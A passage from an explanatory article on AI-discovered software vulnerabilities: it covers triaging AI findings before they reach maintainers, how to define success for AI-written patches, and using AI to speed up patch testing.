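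Whoever reports AI-flagged issues can sort them first, instead of leaving that to the software's maintainers. In a pilot, GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, and its owner Microsoft cut thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports. If there were 2,000 raw findings and each took maintainers 3.5 hours, the full list would take them 7,000 hours, compared with about 350 for the 99 reports.

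Someone still has to check the findings, but companies with paid security staff can do this more easily than volunteers can. Filtering on this scale may also discard some real flaws. Someone would need to investigate a random sample of the rejected findings thoroughly to judge whether the filter was too strict.

### Whether AI can write the patch

If AI could also write reliable patches, maintainers and security teams would be under much less pressure. The password manager company 1Password and the security firm Trail of Bits have disagreed about how often AI-written patches work. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is "not quite as good" at fixing bugs as it is at exploiting them.

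A success rate means little without a definition of success. A patch might stop only the attack used to demonstrate the flaw, or it might remove the flaw so that slightly different attacks fail too. Either kind of patch can break something else. Suppose that out of 100 AI-written patches, 90 stop the demonstrated attack, 70 of those also stop every variation, and 60 of those leave the rest of the program working. Two honest testers could report success rates of 90% and 60% for the same patches.

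A hurried reviewer is most likely to go wrong on the 30 patches that stop the original attack but fail in other ways. Rerunning that attack is quick and gives a clear answer, so a patch that passes looks finished. Catching the other failures would take tests that nobody has written yet. If the reviewer installs all 30, ten will break something and 20 will leave the organisation believing it has closed a hole that is still partly open.

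AI may help more with testing patches than with writing them. A system that could copy a bank's network, install a patch on the copy and run a week's payments through it overnight would make tests much shorter. If a test took half a day instead of five days, testing first would be worthwhile for any flaw with a daily chance of attack below one in 1,250, ten times the limit in the earlier calculation. Security teams would still have to start with the flaws that attackers are already using, but they would have far fewer reasons to install other patches untested.
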